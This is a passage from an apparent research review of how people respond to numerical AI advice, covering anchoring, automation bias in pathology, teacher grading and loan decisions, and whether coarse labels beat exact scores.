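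Other researchers believe that extreme numbers have less influence. Yaniv and Milyavsky cite Wegener and colleagues (2001), among others, for the view that an opinion very far from a person's own has less effect because it falls outside their "latitude of acceptance", an idea from social judgment theory.

Part of this disagreement may come from how researchers measure the effect. Strack and Mussweiler's plausible anchors were about one standard deviation from the average estimate of people who had seen no anchor. The implausible ones were more than ten standard deviations away, except where such a number would have made no logical sense. Increasing the distance roughly tenfold therefore produced about two and a half times as much movement. The pull fell by about three quarters as a share of the distance, but people's estimates ended up further apart. This comparison is rough because the standard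 deviations for the anchors and the estimates come from different groups of people. Still, the pattern resembles the one for distant advice, where WOA fell while absolute movement kept growing.

If extreme numbers lost their pull, they would move people less than milder ones do. Strack and Mussweiler found no sign of this, but their experiment was small and used only two levels of plausibility, so it can't show whether a number stops affecting estimates beyond some point.

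### How can an impossible number have any effect?

Selective accessibility, the theory that people recall facts consistent with the anchor, does not easily explain why an anchor of 900 metres shifts estimates of a whale's length. Strack and Mussweiler, who proposed the theory, argue that people need to think about whales to decide whether one could be longer than 49 metres. To reject 900 metres, they only need to know that no animal is that long.

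The students' response times support this. When the anchor was implausible, they answered the first question about 9% faster but then took about 50% longer to give their own estimate. Apparently, the easy comparison had not brought to mind any facts they could use for the second question.

Strack and Mussweiler suggest that people may adjust from an implausible anchor only until they reach the edge of the range they consider possible, as the insufficient adjustment theory describes. A student who thinks a whale could be at most 40 metres long would then estimate 40 metres whether the anchor was 900 or 9,000 metres. If this is right, making an impossible number more extreme neither strengthens nor weakens its pull. The size of the pull depends on how uncertain the person is. An estate agent who is sure that a flat is worth between $580,000 and $620,000 would move little after seeing an AI's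 valuation of $9 million, while a newcomer to the city might move by hundreds of thousands.

If people simply stopped at the first acceptable value, as this explanation holds, the students should have answered quickly, but they were slow. Strack and Mussweiler therefore suspect that people think further before they answer, though they call their evidence only suggestive. Later tests by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues also counted against a formal version of the adjustment theory.

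An anchor has much less effect on estimates of a different quantity. In another of Strack and Mussweiler's experiments, 32 students first compared one dimension of a famous building with a high or low number, for example by saying whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres. The high and low anchors put their answers 1.75 standard deviations apart when they then estimated the same dimension, but only 0.24 apart when they estimated the building's other dimension, such as the gate's width.

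The effect even reversed when the second question was about something very different. After comparing the Antarctic's winter temperature with −20°C or −50°C, students estimated the temperature in either the Antarctic or Hawaii. On this question and a similar one about philosophers' birth years, the higher anchor raised estimates for the original subject but lowered them for the new one. With only eight students in each group, the sizes of these effects are unreliable. But the reversal is evidence against the idea that any number a person sees will pull their next estimate towards it.

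These experiments differ from AI advice in two ways that could matter. The students had not written down their own estimate before they saw the anchor, so they had no other number to stick to. Also, nobody presented the 900 metres as an answer. If an AI gave that number as its answer, people might decide it was broken and ignore it, or they might assume it had information they lacked.

The experiments on AI advice in earlier sections do not answer this question, because they used only possible numbers. In a direct test, people would estimate a whale's length, see 900 metres presented as either an AI's answer or a random number, and then have a chance to revise their estimate.

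### Advice that is twice the truth

Experiments with algorithms have tested numbers that are possible but badly wrong. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked participants to estimate the size of crowds in photographs, which ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. After an initial estimate, each participant saw advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people.

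In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number. In the third, it was correct for half of the photographs and twice the correct number for the rest. The researchers chose this size of error after trying advice that was 50%, 100% and 150% too high.

People gave the inflated numbers less weight than correct advice. Weight on advice (WOA) was about 11 percentage points lower when the inflated number came from the crowd and more than 14 points lower when it came from the algorithm.

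But a 14-point reduction would protect people only if the weight had been small to begin with. Suppose someone gives an algorithm's correct advice a weight of 0.5 and its inflated advice a weight of 0.36. If they first estimated a crowd of 1,000 correctly and the inflated advice was 2,000, they would raise their estimate to 1,360.

Bogert and colleagues also found a strong interaction between advice quality and question difficulty. Given how they coded the two variables, it implies that the penalty for bad advice was about 15 points smaller for hard photographs than for easy ones. That would leave little or no penalty where the crowds were largest. This makes sense because anyone can count 15 people and see that 30 is wrong, but few people can tell a crowd of 2,000 from one of 4,000. Participants also relied more on advice in general when the photographs were hard, which is when they were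 least able to notice the algorithm's errors.

### A pricing model that overvalued bathrooms

Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people could use an apartment's details to spot a pricing model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. This worked well for ordinary New York apartments, but the model also added $350,000 for a second or third bathroom in a one-bedroom home, where extra bathrooms add little value.

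The researchers used this flaw in their first experiment, which had 1,250 participants. After ten ordinary apartments, everyone saw a real one with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The model priced it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million. The researchers put the unusual apartments last because people may trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

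People who saw the model's price for the real apartment made smaller errors than the model did, so they corrected it to some extent. But they made larger errors than a comparison group that priced the apartment without a model. On the ordinary apartments, by contrast, people with the model did better than people without it, and would have done better still by copying its price.

Anyone who uses advice will do worse when it is wrong, as Collins argued about Rastogi and colleagues' experiments, so the larger errors on the unusual apartment don't by themselves prove bias. But these participants could see the number of bedrooms and bathrooms on the screen, which gave them some reason to treat the model's price differently from the previous ten. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that the model's price acted as an anchor.

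Before the first experiment, the researchers made no prediction about whether seeing how the model worked would help people correct it. People who understand a model may be better at spotting its mistakes, but they may also follow it more readily. Some participants saw the formula, including its $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only which facts the model used and the price it gave. For the apartment with three bathrooms, those who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same result.

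One possible reason is that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. Another is that participants in these two experiments had to guess the model's price before they saw it. People who could see the formula guessed more accurately, so the guess on their screen was higher when they gave their final estimate. In the third experiment, participants instead priced every apartment themselves before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula made no detectable difference to how well they corrected its mistakes.

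The fourth experiment tested the first explanation by not asking its 800 participants to guess the model's price, which removed one possible anchor. They saw the invented three-bathroom apartment again, along with an even stranger one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at more than $1.1 million. People who could see the formula again stayed closer to the inflated prices, so the guessing step can't have been the whole cause.

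Half of the participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. Those who saw it moved further from the model's price for both apartments. Within this group, the researchers found no significant difference between people who could see the formula and people who could not.

The message only drew attention to something already on the screen, without saying that the price was too high or by how much. This suggests that many people had not noticed the clue. To give such warnings in practice, a developer would need a way to recognise unusual cases, and Goldstein and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect them.

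## Do people correct an AI's number when it is wrong?

People who priced unusual apartments with Goldstein and colleagues' faulty model were more accurate than the model but less accurate than people who never saw its price. Whether they corrected the model depends on the standard used. An easy standard is that the final estimate must be closer to the truth than the advice was. Anyone who starts closer than the AI and moves only part of the way towards it will meet this standard, even if the advice made their estimate worse. A stricter standard, which suits estimates that lead to a yes-or-no decision, is that people must keep a correct judgment despite wrong advice.

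### Tumour cells and the 25% line

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) applied the stricter standard to the pathology experiment that *Stuck on Suggestions* later analysed further. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation when the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

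The AI was a working system that detected cells and calculated the percentage from them. The researchers had trained it on one set of breast cancer images and also used it on images from two other sources. It was highly accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with the AI's percentage on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

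The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, however, an expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% line. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake and 38 turned a correct judgment into a wrong one, a net increase of nine wrong classifications.

*Stuck on Suggestions* reports an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 harmful switches divided by all 560 assisted assessments. Those 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate doesn't measure how often experts gave in to wrong advice. Calculating that would require the number of assessments in which the expert was right and the AI was wrong, which the paper doesn't give. If there were 76, the experts gave in half of the time, but if there were 380, they gave in a tenth of the time. For the same reason, 67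 switches out of 560 are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that pathologists were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them.

### Time pressure, experience and confidence

Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues also found that the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure, and they conclude that it makes the bias more severe. But the errors varied so much from case to case that a difference of 8 points between two groups of 19 could easily be chance.

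The evidence is better for all assessments together. The regression weight on the AI's number was 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it. Relying more on the AI when hurried may have been sensible, because hurrying raised the average error of the experts' unaided estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 points. If the AI's typical error was the same as an unhurried expert's, and their errors were unrelated, the best weight on the AI would have risen from 0.50 to 0.56, about as much as the actual weight rose.

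More experienced experts seemed to rely on the AI less. The researchers divided experience into four levels, from under five years to over fifteen, and each step up lowered the normalised ratio by 0.06. Each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, lowered the ratio by 0.03, though this result was of borderline statistical significance.

However, ordinary inconsistency can also raise this ratio, so experienced or confident experts might have scored lower just because their answers varied less. Even if they did rely on the AI less, *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that they may have resisted good advice as well as bad. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

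Confidence during the assisted round had the opposite relationship, with each extra point associated with a ratio 0.08 higher. The paper suggests that people follow the AI more closely when it reassures them, but they may also feel more confident because their estimate ended up close to the AI's.

### Did the experts recognise bad advice?

*Stuck on Suggestions* also splits the assessments by whether the AI's number or the expert's first estimate was closer to the truth, and fits a separate regression to each group. In the 297 assessments where the AI was closer, its number had a weight of 0.74 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.26. In the 234 where the AI was further away, its number had a weight of 0.30 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.64.

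The experts seemed able to tell good advice from bad. The screen showed which cells the AI had detected, so they could check these against the image. But they would have produced the same pattern if they had ignored the AI and re-examined the image themselves.

An expert can appear to follow good AI advice and reject bad advice without using the advice at all. Suppose the true percentage for an image is 40, the expert first says 60, and the AI says 45. Two weeks later, the expert looks more carefully and says 48 without considering the AI's number, but has still moved 12 of the 15 points towards it. On another image, the truth is again 40, the expert first says 42, and the AI says 60. The expert looks again, still ignoring the AI's number, and says 41, which is slightly further from it.

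Simple assumptions give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose the expert and the AI are equally accurate, their errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve, and the true percentages vary much more than the errors do. In the group where the AI was closer, its squared errors average 0.36 times their usual size, and the expert's average 1.64 times theirs. A regression that predicts the truth from both numbers gives the AI a weight of 1.64/(1.64 + 0.36), or 0.82. In the other group, it gives the AI 0.18. An expert who ignores the AI and makes a completely fresh final estimate is also aiming at the truth, so a regression that predicts that estimate from the same two numbers gives the same weights.

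People probably repeat some of their mistakes, and they probably use the advice a little. Let c be the correlation between the expert's errors on the two looks, and let k be a constant share of the distance that the expert moves from the fresh estimate towards the AI. The measured weight on the AI is then:

k + (1 − k) × (1 − c) × w

where w is 0.82 when the AI was closer and 0.18 when it was further away. None of the imaginary experts in this table can tell good advice from bad:

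| Expert | Weight when the AI was closer | Weight when the AI was further away |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI and makes a completely fresh estimate (k = 0, c = 0) | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Moves 30% of the way to the AI and partly repeats old errors (k = 0.3, c = 0.5) | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Moves 30% of the way to the AI from exactly the old estimate (k = 0.3, c = 1) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Measured in the experiment | 0.74 | 0.30 |

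The expert in the second row has no discernment but still shows half of the measured difference, so how much of the difference is real depends on how consistent pathologists are. In *Evaluation of the proliferation marker Ki-67 in gliomas*, two pathologists scored 20 brain tumours twice for a marker of cell growth, with no AI advice. One put 7 of the tumours in a different category the second time, and the other put 12 in a different category. Scoring this marker is a different task from estimating tumour cells, but those estimates are also unreliable. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two pathologists differed by more than 20 percentage points on 51 of 136 slides. In *Digital counting of tissue cells for molecular analysis*, three scorers all agreed poorly with the true cell counts.

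Looking at the images a second time could also explain some of the 38 harmful switches. An expert who first said 27% might have said 22% two weeks later even without the AI, and the AI's wrong answer might have been on the same side of the cutoff by coincidence. To separate the AI's influence from ordinary inconsistency, the researchers would have needed a group of experts who judged the images a second time without the AI.

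### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), an earlier study of real decisions, has a similar problem. It examined call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from public records. If the model estimates a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, the screen also shows a "mandatory" flag, and a screener who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

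A technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real entries. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some cases got a mistaken flag and others were missing one. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done.

Screeners declined to investigate 43% of the cases that were flagged by mistake, compared with 34% of all flagged cases. They were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Scores that were too high made no clear difference to how often they investigated, except in the top range.

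The scores affected screeners' decisions. Before the model arrived, screeners investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved a flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Screeners who ignored the scores completely would also have investigated high-risk cases that the model had underrated, but these screeners seem to have used the scores along with other information.

The screeners heard the call itself, could look up the correct records that the model had failed to read, and had learned to judge cases without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether screeners hired after the model's introduction would do as well. In this study, a score is "wrong" only in the sense that it differs from what the model would have calculated with the right inputs. The study therefore shows that people can catch faulty data when they can see the correct data elsewhere, but not whether they can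 tell when a model with correct data has misjudged a family.

### Wrong marks with the right answer in view

Greek teachers had an easier task, because a checklist on the screen showed them which answers were correct. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers to re-mark one piece of student work, containing five answers, in their own subject. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a human colleague or an AI grading system. That mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one was correct and the fair mark was 2.

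The researchers measured what they call the grading fairness gap:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the mark at 5 had a gap of 3 in either version, while one who raised a harsh 5 to 7 had a gap of 1.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
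| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining unfairness was 22% larger under the AI label. This figure comes from a difference of 0.30, adjusted for teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Better evidence for an asymmetry comes from a direct comparison, in which the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

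The label accounts for only a small part of the uncorrected error. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, they left it an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark, although the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out. The gaps were larger for lenient marks under both labels, perhaps because teachers dislike lowering a student's mark. The averages also don't show whether the AI label led more teachers to leave the 5 untouched or led many teachers to raise it slightly less.

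The experiment differed somewhat from its original plan. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned to recruit 600 teachers and measure how close their marks were to the first grader's. For harsh marks, this is nearly the same as measuring the fairness gap, because a teacher who moves away from the first grader's 5 gets closer to the fair mark of 8. However, the public plan doesn't mention separate harsh and lenient versions, so the asymmetry between them needs replication more than a publicly predicted result would.

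### Why would a harsh AI be harder to overrule?

Goulas and colleagues propose that harshness makes an AI look competent. After marking the work, teachers rated the initial grader's ability, responsibility, fairness and other qualities. The researchers then estimated how much of the label's effect each rating explained. For harsh marks, they attribute 73% to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap.

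The ratings don't fit this explanation well. Teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions, though by less when the mark was harsh. If the AI label lowers perceived ability, it can widen the gap through ability only when teachers who thought better of the grader corrected the mark more, but the explanation requires that they corrected it less. Interviewed for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou called the contrast between teachers' views and their behaviour the most surprising finding, and said that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

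The asymmetry could also come from how teachers treat colleagues. They rated a human grader differently depending on whether the mark was harsh or lenient, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They may have seen a colleague's harsh mark as unkind or careless and wanted to correct it, but seen an AI's harsh mark as the result of a fixed rule. In that case, the human label increased correction and the AI label had no effect. Showing a third group the mark without a source could have tested this.

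The AI label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. It was small and not significant in groups such as older teachers and science teachers. The intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain. The results do not support the idea that people comfortable with technology are better at catching its mistakes.

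Teachers had little at stake, since each completed survey earned only a €0.50 donation to charity and no real student received the mark. Each teacher also marked only one piece of work and never learned whether the mark was right, so they could not find out that the AI grader was unreliable.

### Learning that an assistant is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people the chance to correct an AI when it was wrong. Their four experiments used questions with two possible answers, so they did not measure movement towards a number. Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability and gave their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, and could change their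 own answer after each discussion.

In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers counted how many participants ended up choosing its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, and others got no feedback:

| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Followed a chatbot that had always been right | Followed a chatbot that had always been wrong |
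|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: participant was confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: participant was confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Feedback made people much less willing to follow the chatbot that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference, so the gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could be due to chance. The third experiment is the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned its 420 participants to receive feedback or no feedback.

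Feedback did not make people fully sceptical. In the first experiment, 61% still followed a chatbot after learning that it had been wrong four times out of four. Participants were unsure of their answers to these questions, and Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40% would have switched by chance. But with only two options, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer. Most participants did not do this, even though they rated the chatbot's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

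Without feedback, participants in the second experiment knew enough to reject some of the chatbot's errors but did not conclude that it was unreliable. When they disagreed with it in the early discussions, they switched to its answer 83% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. By the final question, they followed both kinds of chatbot almost equally.

People's trust in the chatbot started high and fell only when they saw it make mistakes. In the fourth experiment, all participants got feedback and discussed the questions with either a chatbot or another person. When they disagreed with their advisor in the first discussion, 83% switched to the chatbot's answer and 50% to the other person's. By the final question, 90% followed a chatbot that had always been right and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisors were 51% and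 45%, so a good record made little difference to whether people followed them.

These percentages may be too high for an AI that only displays an answer. In the third experiment, some participants saw only one line stating the supposedly correct answer, with no discussion. With feedback, 25% followed this hint if earlier hints had always been right, and 6% if they had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Feedback mattered here too, but participants followed the bare answer much less often than a chatbot's arguments. The students in the first three experiments also earned nothing extra for being right.

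People may find it easier to spot a bad advisor when the advice is a number than when it is a choice between two options. Jones and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in which people estimated the dates of historical events and learned to discount poor advisors without feedback. An advisor who dates the American constitution to 1450 clearly doesn't know the subject, while a wrong choice between two options often looks as reasonable as the right one. Numerical feedback is also more informative, because someone who learns that an AI's forecasts are usually 10% too high can subtract the excess and keep using them.

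But either kind of feedback requires someone to know the correct answer. Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells by eye because counting them takes too long for routine work, so they would rarely find out how far off an AI's estimate was.

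## Does a label lead to better decisions than a number?

A laboratory uses an estimate of the tumour cells in a sample to decide whether to run a genetic test, and a bank uses a risk score to decide whether to approve a loan. When a number is needed only for a yes-or-no decision, an AI could give a label instead, such as "enough cells" or "approve". Replacing a fine-grained score with a few categories is called coarsening.

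A number shows people how far the AI's estimate is from their own, so they can move part of the way towards it. A label is easier to act on, because someone who sees "60% likely to repay" has to work out whether 60% is high enough. A label may also prevent people from misreading the score.

### Close to a cutoff

Suppose a test needs at least 25% tumour cells, as in the pathology experiment, and the AI's estimate is 34%. One judge first estimates 22%, moves halfway to the AI's estimate and ends at 28%, above the cutoff. Another starts at 15%, also moves halfway and ends at 24.5%, still below it. The second judge moved further (9.5 points against 6), but only the first judge's decision changed.

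If the true figure is 20%, the first judge has gone from a correct decision to a wrong one. The second judge's decision is still correct, and their estimate is slightly closer to the truth than before.

A judge who starts below the cutoff will cross it if:

initial estimate > (cutoff − WOA × advice) / (1 − WOA)

With advice of 34% and a weight of advice (WOA) of 0.5, everyone who starts above 16% ends above the 25% cutoff. With a WOA of 0.3, only those who start above about 21% do. Whether advice changes a decision therefore depends on how far the initial estimate is from the cutoff, as well as on how much the advice moves it.

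If the AI gives only the label "above 25%", the second judge can't tell whether the AI's estimate was 34% or 90%. If the AI's estimates above 25% average 60%, the judge may treat the label as an estimate of 60%. Moving halfway from 15% to 60% gives 37.5%, which is above 25%, so the label changes the decision even though the number did not.

A number also helps people decide which disagreements to look into. No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* describes a system for assessing pupils' writing in which an AI and human judges both compare pairs of texts. The AI compares thousands of pairs, and the organisation turns its comparisons into scores on a scale from about 300 to 700. In one pair where a human disagreed with the AI, the AI's scores were 643 and 644, so the disagreement hardly mattered. If the AI had only named the better text, this case would have looked the same as one where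 its scores were 100 points apart. Schools get a list of disagreements in order of size, so they can start with the largest. In the organisation's own review of the large disagreements, the human judge was wrong every time.

### How can less information help?

A label can make weak advice more persuasive, as it did for the judge who started at 15%. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose using this effect on purpose. In their theory, a well-chosen label can shrink "disagreement regions". These are the combinations of a person's own view and the AI's score for which the person decides differently from an ideal decision-maker with the same information.

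Suppose a loan specialist should approve any loan with at least a 50% chance of repayment. The AI has seen everything the specialist has, so the ideal decision-maker simply follows its score. But the specialist averages the score with their own estimate. If the AI's scores above 50% average 80%, and the specialist treats the label "above 50%" as 80%, the two kinds of advice have these effects:

| Specialist's own estimate | AI's score | Final estimate after seeing the score | Final estimate after seeing the label |
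|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 60% | 47.5% (deny) | 57.5% (approve) |
| 35% | 95% | 65% (approve) | 57.5% (approve) |
| 15% | 90% | 52.5% (approve) | 47.5% (deny) |

The specialist should approve all three loans. The label corrects the decision on the first, because it groups a score of 60% with much higher scores. But it weakens the advice on the third, where the exact score would have been high enough to overcome the specialist's doubts. Whether the label helps overall depends on how many loans are like the first and how many are like the third.

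Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best label would always do better than the exact score if the specialist misjudged scores and the system's designer knew the specialist's own view of each application. They assume that a higher score never makes the specialist less favourable to a loan, and that the specialist treats a label as some weighted average of the scores it covers. In principle, labels can help both people who give an AI too much weight and people who give it too little.

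In practice, the designer rarely knows what each specialist thinks and has to use one threshold for everyone. Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend the score at which someone who knew nothing else would start approving loans:

threshold = loss from a bad loan / (loss from a bad loan + gain from a good loan)

This is close to the best single threshold if small changes to the threshold have little effect on who follows the label, and if the people who follow it are fairly typical. Even then, the theory doesn't guarantee that a label will lead to better decisions than the exact score, so Dreyfuss and Hoong compared the two in an experiment.

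A drawback of labels is that they fix the threshold in advance. By the formula, the threshold is 50% if a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns. If a bad loan loses three times as much, the threshold is 75%, and a label based on 50% will encourage the bank to approve loans it should refuse. A bank that has the exact score can change its threshold without a new label.

### The loan experiment

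Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience in October and November 2024. The specialists reviewed simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. They saw facts such as the size of the loan, the applicant's income and time in their current job, and three credit scores. For each application, they estimated the chance that the applicant would repay on time, then approved or denied the loan. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision, whether an approval or a denial, so the recommended threshold for approval was 50%.

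The AI was a model trained on about 300,000 applicants with known repayment records. After ten practice decisions without it, each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they had no AI, and in another they saw its exact score. In the other three they saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The researchers expected the 50% threshold to work best and included the other two for comparison.

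| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions | Difference from the 50% label (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Label with a 50% threshold | 73.8% | – |
| Exact score | 69.8% | −4.0 |
| Label with a 30% threshold | 68.8% | −5.0 |
| No AI | 67.8% | −6.0 |
| Label with a 70% threshold | 66.6% | −7.2 |

The specialists would have been correct 66% of the time if they had approved every loan, and 82% of the time if they had always followed the AI. With the 50% label, they closed about a third of the gap between their accuracy with the exact score and the AI's 82%.

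The other two labels were no better than the exact score. With a 70% threshold, the label "below 70" covers many loans that the specialist should approve, such as those with a score of 60%. With a 30% threshold, "above 30" covers many that the specialist should deny. The specialists did take the threshold into account, approving more of the loans both above and below it as it rose. But they couldn't recover the information that a badly placed threshold had removed.

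The benefit of the 50% label is less certain than its size suggests. The standard error of its advantage over the exact score implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 7.3 points. Specialists saw different applications in different conditions, and when Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for this, the advantage fell to 2.9 points but remained statistically significant. Among the 96 specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, the adjusted advantage was 1.8 points and not significant. The smaller sample may explain the lack of significance, but the estimate was also lower. However, the 50% label did better than the exact score at every position in the order of the five conditions.

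The label helped most when the AI's score was near the threshold, as the theory predicts. For scores from 34% to 66%, specialists made 66.3% of decisions correctly with the label and 57.8% with the exact score. Outside that range, the label's advantage was about three percentage points. These figures come from cases where the researchers had also recorded the specialist's own first estimate.

Specialists also decided faster with the label. They took 42.6 seconds per application, about three seconds less than with the exact score. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that a label takes less effort to interpret.

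At the end, the researchers let the specialists choose what kind of help they wanted. Sixty-nine chose the exact score, 45 chose a label and 35 chose no AI. Many of those who wanted a label picked a threshold above 50%, although the 70% label had done worst. Dreyfuss and Hoong think this may be because the specialists are trained to look for clearly good applicants. If so, letting people choose their own labels could remove much of the benefit.

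### Who gained from the label?

The gains varied between specialists. After the adjustment for different applications, the 50% label improved men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6 compared with no AI, though both groups were about equally accurate without AI. Compared with the exact score, the label improved men's accuracy by 4.8 points and women's by 1.4, but this difference between the sexes could be due to chance. Less experienced specialists seemed to gain more than experienced ones, by 7.2 points against 3.7 compared with no AI, but this difference could also be due to chance.

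It is more informative to split the specialists by their scores on a separate test of whether people tend to give an AI's signals too much or too little weight. The 113 who scored lower, and so were more inclined to underweight the AI, were 4.4 points more accurate with the label than with the exact score. The 36 who scored higher were 2.7 points less accurate with the label, but that difference could be due to chance. The label's effect on accuracy differed significantly between the two groups.

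This pattern suggests that the label worked by making people follow advice they would otherwise have given too little weight. Specialists who already followed the AI closely had little to gain from firmer advice. But Dreyfuss and Hoong divided the specialists in ten ways, including by age, gender and several biases, so some differences would probably have looked significant by chance.

They also used a statistical model to predict which threshold would suit each person. Based on its predictions, 55% of the specialists would stay on the 50% label, 30% would move to the 70% label and 15% would move to the 30% label. These assignments were predicted to raise accuracy by another 2.5 points, but that estimate is based on only ten decisions per person in each condition, and the researchers had not yet tested it on new decisions.

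### What if the AI is wrong?

The loan experiment strongly favoured advice that made people follow the AI, because a specialist's own judgment added no information about whether an applicant would repay beyond what the AI's score already gave. The specialists would have done best by ignoring their own views, which is why Dreyfuss and Hoong say that they could not have overweighted the AI in this setting.

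Even here, a label that makes people follow the AI more often will make them follow more of its mistakes. The paper doesn't report how the specialists did on the loans the AI got wrong. If they were equally likely to follow the AI's implied recommendation whether it was right or wrong, their measured accuracy implies that they followed it 81% of the time with the exact score and 87% with the label. By this rough estimate, in every 1,000 loans the label would add about 51 correct decisions where the AI was right and remove about 11 where it was wrong.

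The trade was worthwhile because the AI was right so often. A firmer label improves accuracy if the AI is right in more than half of the decisions the label changes. Calculations in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise show that greater willingness to take advice helps when the AI is much more accurate than people and hurts when it is less accurate.

A label sways people less than a very high score does, which helps when that score is badly wrong. In the earlier example, the specialist who thought there was a 15% chance of repayment would approve the loan after seeing a score of 90% but deny it after seeing the label. If the applicant would have defaulted, the label prevents a mistake. But a label sways people more than a score just above the threshold does, and the AI is wrong more often there. If its scores are accurate on average, it is wrong on 40% of the loans it scores at 60%, compared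 with 10% of those it scores at 90%.

Labels can mislead experts. DHInsights (2026) reports two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence, even though the treatment had no effect in one of the experiments. These results don't show that a number would have misled the doctors less.

### When people know something the AI doesn't

Replacing a number with a label does more harm when people have useful information of their own. Suppose an AI estimates that one loan applicant has a 55% chance of repaying and another has a 95% chance. A loan officer then interviews both applicants and learns things the AI didn't know, which should cut each applicant's odds of repaying to a third of the AI's estimate. The officer should lower the chances to about 29% and 86%, and approve only the second loan.

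If the officer sees "above 50%" for both applicants, and such scores average 80%, the correct estimate for each is about 57%. The officer reasons correctly and approves both loans, but the label has removed the information needed to tell the applicants apart.

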